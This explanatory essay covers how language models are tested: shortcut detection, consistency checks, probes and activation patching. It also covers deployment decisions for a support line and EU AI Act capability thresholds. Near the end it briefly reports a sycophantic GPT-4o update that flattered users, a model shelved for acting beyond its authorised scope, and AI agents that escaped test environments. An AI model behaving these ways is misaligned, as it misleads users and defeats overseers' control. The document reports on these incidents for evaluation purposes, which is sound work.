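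Alterations are most informative when the tester has a particular shortcut in mind. Harding and Sharadin describe work from 2019 on BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from three simple rules, including accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. Under that rule, "the pilot thanked the nurse" follows from "the nurse thanked the pilot". BERT's score fell on items written so that the rules gave the wrong answer.

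In a second experiment on BERT, which Fodor also reports, researchers found an unsuspected shortcut. They trained the model on logic problems produced by one sampling method, and it solved new problems from the same method almost perfectly. They then tested it on problems drawn from the same space of possible problems by a different method. People could see no overall difference between the two sets, but BERT's accuracy dropped, and it fell close to chance on the harder problems. It had relied on statistical patterns that the first sampling method left in the data. For instance, the answer might have been "true" more often for problems with many rules.

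Finding a shortcut this way requires control over the training data, which outsiders do not have for commercial models. They can still write test items by two unrelated methods and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Matching scores rule out only the shortcuts that would have worked on one set and failed on the other.

### Consistency

Researchers can also check a model's answers against each other. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then apply them by recognising, writing or editing examples. The models usually gave good definitions but often failed to apply them. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, filled a blank in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't.

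Mancoridis and colleagues called this "Potemkin understanding", after the painted façades that Prince Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions will catch nearly all of their misunderstandings. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, the same questions will miss those errors, and the exam may be a poor test of the model.

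A model can fail these tests even if it has learned the concept, because using a concept often takes an additional skill. Many people can explain what a sonnet is and recognise a bad one but can't write a good one. Similarly, a model that fails to produce a rhyme may have learned what a rhyme is but lack control over sounds, which it has learned about mainly through spelling. Asking it to recognise examples is a fairer test of the concept than asking it to write them.

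Consistency checks are practical because they need no answer key. Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 stories in which a character has a false belief, then shows it each story in a new conversation and asks whether the belief is false. If the model answers no for 30 of them, either the story or the judgement must be wrong each time. Its answers for the other 70 are consistent but could still be wrong, so passing the check does not prove that the model is right.

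Keyon Vafa and colleagues used a stricter consistency test to look for a **world model**, an internal representation that matches the structure of some part of the world. They trained a language model on sequences of turns from New York taxi rides, without giving it a map. The model learned to continue a route with turns that were nearly always legal.

That sounds like knowledge of the streets, but legal turns are an easy standard. If going straight on is allowed at 90% of junctions, a program that always goes straight will be right 90% of the time without knowing where it is. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared what the model predicted after different routes:

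- If two routes end at the same junction, the same onward journeys should be possible after both. Going north and then east around a block leads to the same corner as going east and then north, so a turn that the model allows after one route and forbids after the other reveals an error.
- If two routes end at different junctions, the model should allow some onward journey after one that it forbids after the other.

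The model did badly on these comparisons. The street map that the researchers drew from its predictions contained impossible street configurations. Because of this flaw, the model was far less able to reach its destination when the researchers forced it to take detours. An ordinary test of its next turns would not have revealed the flaw.

People who know a city well also have distorted mental maps of it, and few could draw one without impossible streets. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against holding models to standards that humans would not meet. The taxi model's trouble with detours is therefore better evidence against it than its distorted map, because a good driver can cope with a closed road. Its failure shows that good directions are weak evidence of a usable map. But the model was small and trained on one kind of data, so a general model may still have a usable map of New York.

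### Decoding what is inside

A model's written reasoning can be a misleading account of how it reached its answer, at least in models of the generation these studies tested. Fodor describes a study that inserted a mistake near the beginning of the reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the model gave the same answer as before more than 60% of the time, which suggests that the answer often did not depend on the text, although the model may sometimes have corrected the mistake. In another study, training a Llama model with written reasoning raised its arithmetic score from 79% to 95%, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler still gave 94%.

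Researchers with access to a model's parameters can examine the computation itself. As a model reads a text, it represents each token at each stage of processing by a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that tries to recover some fact from them. The simplest kind is linear. To recover the latitude of a city, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

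estimated latitude = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + constant

Researchers fit a probe's weights on some cities and test it on others. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did this in 2023 with Meta's Llama 2 models. They could estimate latitude and longitude from the activations for place names, and dates from the activations for historical figures, works of art and news headlines. The models had learned from text alone, so they had evidently organised some of what they read by place and time.

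This is evidence of stored knowledge more than of reasoning. A model may represent where Paris and Rome are and still fail to work out where C is relative to A when A is north of B and C is east of B. A probe can also find patterns that the model never uses. Similarly, the temperature of a laptop's case indicates how hard the processor is working, but cooling the case would not change the result of a calculation.

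*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two definitions of capability with the same gap between them. Under the first, a model can add if its outputs match those of addition over a stated range of inputs. Under the second, it can add if any part of it is able to perform addition, even if that part is never active, so a model could meet this definition and still get every sum wrong. *Machine understanding* makes a similar point about people. We would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they often misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed that their brain encoded it.

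### Changing what is inside

To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change it inside the model and watch the answer. Suppose David puts wine in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge. In one version of the story David watches her, and in the other he is out. An experiment on his belief could go as follows:

1. Give the model the version in which David watches, and record the activations at a chosen place in the computation.
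2. Give it the version in which David is out. It should answer that he will look in the garage.
3. Run the second version again, but replace the activations at the chosen place with the recorded ones.
4. See whether the answer changes to the fridge.
5. Repeat the replacement at other places, and ask where the wine really is. Neither should have the same effect.

If the answer about David changes and the answer about the wine does not, the replaced activations probably carry information about what David knows, and the model uses it. The location of the replacement matters, because replacing everything just before the answer would copy the answer across, which would not be evidence about belief. If the answer about David doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information in several places.

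In an early success, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of legal moves in the game of Othello and used probes to recover the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on that board. So the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves, which the probes alone could not have shown.

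Two groups have applied these methods to belief. Wentao Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell whether a statement was true from a character's point of view and whether it was true in fact, and found that activations in small open models contained both kinds of information. They then pushed the activations in the directions the probes had found, and the models' answers to theory of mind questions changed, so the information probably has some influence. But pushing a whole direction is imprecise and might also shift something simpler, such as a preference for the first place mentioned in the story.

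Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) traced the process in more detail by swapping activations between matched stories. The Llama model they studied gave each character, object and state an internal marker of its order in the story. When a question named a character and an object, the model used these markers to retrieve the matching state. If the story made clear that one character could see what another was doing, the model retrieved information about the second character in a further step. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can have a working procedure for tracking who knows what. However, the stories were short and followed a template, and the model may handle a novel or an argument between friends differently.

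### How belief tracking develops

Researchers can also see which skills appear first in a model, because some developers publish copies saved at many points during training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested saved copies from two families of open models, Olmo2 and Pythia. It examined only the probabilities that the models gave to possible endings, not their activations.

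The 192 stories followed the pattern of David and the wine. Each ended either with a mention of belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or without one ("David goes to get the wine from the"). The researchers compared the probabilities of the old and new locations:

log-odds = log₂ (probability of old location / probability of new location)

If the model assigns a probability of 40% to "garage" and 10% to "fridge", the log-odds of "garage" over "fridge" are log₂ 4 = 2. Any positive value counts as correct if David missed the move and wrong if he saw it.

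Only the two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, improved clearly, and they did so late in training. Neither model size nor the amount of training data was enough alone. Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters but was trained on only 299 billion tokens, and it stayed at chance. The smallest Olmo2 model was trained on 4 trillion tokens but improved little.

The table shows how often the largest Olmo2 model preferred the old location, calculated from its reported accuracy. The figures are averages over all of its initial training, so they do not describe the finished model.

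| | "David thinks…" | "David goes to get…" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move (old location correct) | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David saw the move (old location wrong) | 49.7% | 21.9% |

Changing the verb moved the model's preference by 38 points in the upper row and 28 in the lower one, while changing what David saw moved it by only 18 and 8. A model that tracked David's belief would differ greatly between the rows and hardly at all between the columns. The model responded to his knowledge, but more to the word "thinks", probably because writers often use that word when somebody is mistaken. Later training in following instructions greatly improved the results for stories in which David had missed the move and the ending did not mention belief, but it did not remove the effect of "thinks".

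Rivière and colleagues also asked the model about the facts of each story. It learned to report where the wine was at the start and at the end before it became good at questions about beliefs. One would expect this order if tracking beliefs depends on tracking events, but an easier skill would appear sooner even if the two were unrelated. Other answers were inconsistent. The model could name Marta as the person who moved the wine to the fridge, but it favoured the garage when asked where she thinks the wine is. It also tended to name Marta when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, although it was David. Rewording the factual questions made little difference.

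Rivière and colleagues suggest that such a model may have overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to reason about minds. Their models are small by the standards of 2026, and the best current ones do far better on stories like these. But the wine stories are also a warning for people who test larger models, because a test containing only false-belief stories that end with "thinks" would have given this small model much too high a score.

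### What each combination of findings supports

The table gives the strongest reasonable claim about a model that scores well on a test, except in the fifth row, where the model scores poorly.

| Findings | What a tester can claim |
|---|---|
| A high score and no further checks | The model performs well on these items under these conditions |
| The score falls when only names, numbers or wording change | Part of the score depends on features of the original items, and the altered score is the better estimate |
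| The score holds on altered items, but related answers contradict each other | The model can answer this type of question, but may fail when a task combines several types |
| The score holds and related answers agree | The model has the capability over the range of items tested, by an unknown process |
| A probe finds the relevant information, but the score is low | The information is present, and the model either does not use it or needs a different prompt |
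| The score holds, related answers agree, and changing the information inside the model changes the answers as predicted | The model has the capability over the range tested, and there is evidence of how it works |

Testers who can reach a model only through a company's service cannot use the methods in the last two rows, because those require access to the model's activations.

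## Using the measurements to decide on deployment

After a model is tested, somebody still has to decide whether to use it for a particular job. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to inform such decisions. In it, OpenAI researchers studied CLIP, the company's own model for matching images to descriptions. Users of CLIP can invent their own categories, so no fixed test covers everything they might do with it. When the researchers had CLIP sort photographs of faces and included categories for animals and criminals, it put some people into those categories. Adding the category "child" greatly reduced the number of young people misclassified in this way, although CLIP itself had not changed. The researchers concluded that a model should not be called "better" only because it is more accurate, and that testers should consider where people will use it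 and whom it will affect.

Such decisions are hard for developers too. The predictable fall in average error that Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022 encourages them to build larger models before anyone knows which skills those models will acquire. The 2020 workshop on GPT-3 had already asked, as Tamkin and colleagues record, which tests could qualify a model for a particular context. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

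1. Describe the use.
2. Rate its demands.
3. Compare them with the model's capability profile.
4. Test the whole workflow.
5. Set limits.
6. Monitor the results.

### Describing the use and rating its demands

Suppose a furniture shop wants a language model to answer its support line. "Customer service" is too vague to test, so the shop needs to write down who contacts it, what they ask, which records the model can read, what the model can do without approval, and what happens when it makes a mistake.

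Real customer messages are the best guide to what a deployment will demand of the model. Suppose a customer writes on the 14th that she posted a chair back on the 3rd and that the ten days for a refund are up. Under the shop's policy, the ten days start when the chair reaches the warehouse, which was on the 9th. The model needs a little temporal reasoning to work out that the refund is due by the 19th. It also has to recognise that she is counting from the wrong day, because if it gives her only the date, she may still believe that the shop has broken its promise.

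The shop could use ADeLe's rubrics to rate a sample of messages like this one. But few organisations have a suitable collection of their own tasks, and asking employees to rate every case would take too long. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) therefore used a simpler method in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They asked 410 employees to pick the five most important activities in their jobs and, for each one, to design a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. People in hospitality, sales and client care gave theory of mind 1.7 points more than the average across all jobs.

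### Comparing the demands with a profile

If the shop has ratings, it can subtract each demand from the model's capability to get a margin. In this invented example, the model is at level 3.5 for mind modelling and 4.5 for logical reasoning, and both curves have a slope of 1.5. The last column applies the logistic formula from ADeLe's capability curves to the smallest margin only.

| Request | Mind modelling needed | Logical reasoning needed | Smallest margin | Chance of meeting that demand |
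|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my sofa? | 1 | 1 | +2.5 | 98% |
| When is my refund due? | 1 | 3 | +1.5 | 90% |
| Why have you broken your promise? (The customer has misread the policy) | 4 | 3 | −0.5 | 32% |

A positive margin is not enough, because a model whose capability just equals the demand fails half the time. For a 90% chance of success, the margin must be:

margin = ln 9 / slope ≈ 2.2 / slope

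With a slope of 1.5, that is about one and a half levels. With a slope of 0.5, it is 4.4 levels, so this model could not reach 90% on any request with a demand of level 1 or higher. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system can be easier to deploy than a more accurate one if people can identify the demands that cause its failures. The shop's staff would then know which requests to take over.

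The employees' points can't be used for this calculation because they express how important a capability is, not how much of it a task requires. Prunty and colleagues used them as weights in an average of each system's capabilities. The resulting suitability score can rank systems, but it is not a probability of success. At one company, with 35 respondents, communicating and researching were the clearest opportunities for AI, while problem solving was important but most of the systems were poorly suited to it. A support line involves both communicating and problem solving, so the shop would still get a mixed answer from this result.

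The detailed profiles also made little difference to the choice of system. Of the six that Prunty and colleagues profiled, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 work activities. The order of the others changed little, and mainly for social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini rose to the top of the four weaker systems. A buyer using an overall score would have picked the same winner, which weakens the case for using detailed profiles to choose between models. The profiles may still help a buyer see where the chosen model will fail.

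Employees may also overlook capabilities they use without noticing. They seldom chose metacognition, which includes knowing what one does not know. This ability is very important in customer support, because a model that invents a returns policy may do more harm than one that passes the customer to a person.

### Deciding which requests to answer

The shop does not have to choose between using the model for everything and rejecting it. It can let the model answer some requests and send the rest to staff. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, an error costs 9 and handing a request over costs nothing. If p is the chance of success, the expected value of answering is:

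p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

This is positive only when p is above 90%. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests, of which 600 have a 95% chance of success and 400 have a 57.5% chance. On average, each of the 600 gains 0.5 and each of the 400 loses 3.25.

| Policy | From the 600 | From the 400 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | +300 | −1,300 | −1,000 |
| Answer only above 90% | +300 | 0 | +300 |
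| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's average success rate over all 1,000 requests is 80%. A manager who knew only this average would expect to lose 1 per request and reject the model. The gain of 300 comes entirely from using an assessor to tell the two groups apart.

The rule depends on accurate percentages. If the 600 requests really had an 88% chance of success, only seven points below the prediction, answering them would lose 120. The assessor based on ADeLe's ratings was wrong by an average of 3.7 points on unfamiliar benchmarks. The shop should therefore check the predictions on its own requests, and set its threshold somewhat above 90% until it has done so.

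If an error does c times as much harm as a success does good, the model should answer only when p exceeds c / (1 + c). For a wrong delivery date, c might be 4, which gives a threshold of 80%. For bad advice about a wardrobe that has come loose from the wall, c might be 99, which gives a threshold of 99%. If handing over takes staff time worth half as much as a success, the threshold in the original example falls from 90% to 85%, because the alternative to answering is then a small loss instead of zero.

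An average can also hide worse service for some customers. If the assessor predicts a low chance of success on messages in imperfect English, the customers who write them will wait longer for a reply, even if the policy is profitable overall. The shop can check for this by comparing handover rates across groups of customers.

### Testing the whole workflow

A profile describes the model, but customers will deal with the model together with the order records, the shop's instructions and the staff. Burnell and colleagues consider it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the important workflows where it will be used. They think cognitive tests help explain and correct failures, while workflow tests inform the decision to deploy.

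A medical trial reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) shows how badly a good score can mislead. In the trial, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

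| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | No worse than people using the models | No worse than people using the models |

The models had the relevant knowledge, but much of it did not reach the participants' final answers. Participants left out important symptoms and did not always use the model's correct suggestions. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the trial is strong evidence that testing the model alone can miss the step where a service fails.

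The shop's pilot should therefore involve real customers, with an employee checking each reply before it goes out. The shop should judge the pilot by what customers understand and do next. In the refund example, the reply should contain the right date, and the customer should also understand why the ten days have not passed.

A pilot with no serious errors can still miss rare ones. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 conversations is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A pilot of that size with no serious errors therefore rules out rates well above 1%, but not 1% itself. At that rate, a line with 1,000 requests a week would have about ten serious errors a week.

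### Setting limits and monitoring

A company can use the pilot's results to decide what the model may do by itself. The model might look up orders and explain the policy, while an employee approves every refund and takes over when a customer disputes the facts. The law also sets some limits. In the European Union, companies have been required since 2 August 2026 to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

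Monitoring is necessary because the supplier may change the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests included none specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the good results.

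The same change could have hurt the furniture shop. An overly agreeable model may confirm that the refund is late just because the customer insists it is. It might still answer written questions about refund dates as accurately as before, so the shop should also test how it responds to an angry customer who is wrong.

The refusal rule provides a simple check for changes of this kind. If 600 requests each have a 95% chance of success, the model should get about 570 right, and chance alone would rarely move that by more than about ten. A total of 550 would suggest that the predictions no longer fit, even though the success rate would still be 92%. The shop should then check whether the cause is a new version of the model, a new policy or a new kind of request. It can count successes only if it keeps reviewing a sample of conversations after the pilot ends.

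### Danger thresholds and tests of conduct

The shop wants to know whether a model is good enough. The companies that develop the most powerful models also ask whether a model is too dangerous to release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers have tied their deployment decisions to internal capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, for example in carrying out cyberattacks, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back.

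Weak prompts can make a model look less capable than it is. A shop that underestimates a model's ability to answer customers loses a useful tool, but a developer that underestimates its ability to hack may release a dangerous model without the necessary safeguards. A developer that wants to launch also has a reason not to test thoroughly for hacking ability, which is one argument for using outside testers.

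Crossing a capability threshold can change the conditions of a model's release without preventing it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 with safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. In internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This problem concerns what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies "propensities" and leave them out of their ten faculties, though they call them critical for deployment decisions. A model could score excellently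 on every capability scale and still have this problem. The shop would face a small version of it if a model with permission to look up orders started changing them.

### How EU law treats generality

The EU's AI Act turns ideas such as generality and capability into legal categories. It requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not define significant generality. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the text does not settle whether a model that is general only within a single field can qualify. ESM3, a model of proteins, may be such a model.

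In practice, size serves as a proxy for generality. The Act's recitals guide its interpretation, and one suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 operations as an indicator of generality for models that can generate text, speech, images or video.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published outside experts' proposals for measuring these concepts more directly. The proposals do not represent the Commission's position. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggest using ADeLe. They reduce a list of 14 abilities to four to limit the work for developers: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative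 and logical reasoning. The abilities they leave out include mind modelling, navigation and planning, though they accept that others might choose differently.

They then average a model's levels on the four abilities and compare the result with a threshold.

| Model | Average level |
|---|---|
| Davinci-002 (175 billion parameters) | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (405 billion) | 3.73 |
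| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model (14 billion) | 4.13 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |

Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers but describe 4.0 as a level that would include models people would consider truly general, such as GPT-4o. However, by their own averages, GPT-4o would fall just short. Llama-3.1-405B would also fail, while a DeepSeek model with about a thirtieth of Llama's parameters would pass. Whether a model passes depends almost entirely on the threshold, since replacing the ordinary average with stricter kinds made little difference.

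Davinci-002, one of the models closest to the original GPT-3, easily meets the recital's test of a billion parameters but scores far below any threshold the study considered. Whether it is general depends on whether "general" refers to the range of tasks a model attempts or the level it reaches. Zhou and colleagues argue that range and level can be separated only when capabilities are defined against demands, as in ADeLe. Averaging the capability levels combines range and level again.

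### Models with systemic risk

The Act imposes further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that this threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would soon exceed it, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

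Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would measure capability with benchmarks instead. Their procedure is to:

1. choose a varied set of benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming;
2. use principal component analysis to give each benchmark a weight;
3. calculate a weighted score for the model;
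4. compare it with the score of a reference model chosen by the authorities.

A model that scores poorly on individual benchmarks would not need to be tested on the rest. This method can detect improvements from better training data, which a count of operations misses. But the study's example uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as its reference, and most leading models are now far stronger. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. They also acknowledge that the result can only be as general as the benchmarks, and that a programming test would reveal little about biological capabilities.

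Those specific capabilities matter most in the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess and reduce risks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) classifies benchmark questions using a list based on the code, with entries that include cyberattacks, deception, autonomy and avoiding human oversight. Deceiving someone requires a good idea of what they believe, so the theory of mind that makes a model suitable for a support line may also be a reason to test it for manipulation.

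The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it has begun enforcement by asking them questions. The AI Office, which supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the requests covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market. In November, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. Incident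 reports are useful because they can reveal conduct that no benchmark in the basket measures.

### Broad measurement or the intended use

The furniture shop could reasonably skip the capability profile and test the model on its own requests. Such a test costs less, uses the shop's own customers and records, and measures what the shop cares about. The medical trial supports this approach, since the models' near-perfect knowledge of the conditions did not make them useful to the public. Prunty and colleagues also have not yet checked their suitability scores against results in real workplaces.

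But a pilot on current requests won't show how well the model handles new ones, such as when the shop starts selling cots or customers ask about a safety recall. A profile gives the shop some basis for predicting this, and it can also help explain failures in the pilot. If the model fails mostly when customers hold mistaken beliefs, the shop can send those cases to staff and let the model handle the rest. The shop couldn't do this if it knew only that 20% of replies were wrong.

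Users also don't keep to the intended use, as the players of AI Dungeon showed. People may ask a support line for legal or medical advice. Limits on inputs reduce this problem, but the shop has to know what the model might do before deciding which limits it needs.

For a single, stable use, a good test of the workflow should count for more than any capability profile. The profile is most useful for deciding what to include in that test. The developer of a general model has no single intended use to test, and it also has to look for dangerous capabilities that no honest customer would ask for. It therefore needs both broad measurement and tests of the model's conduct.
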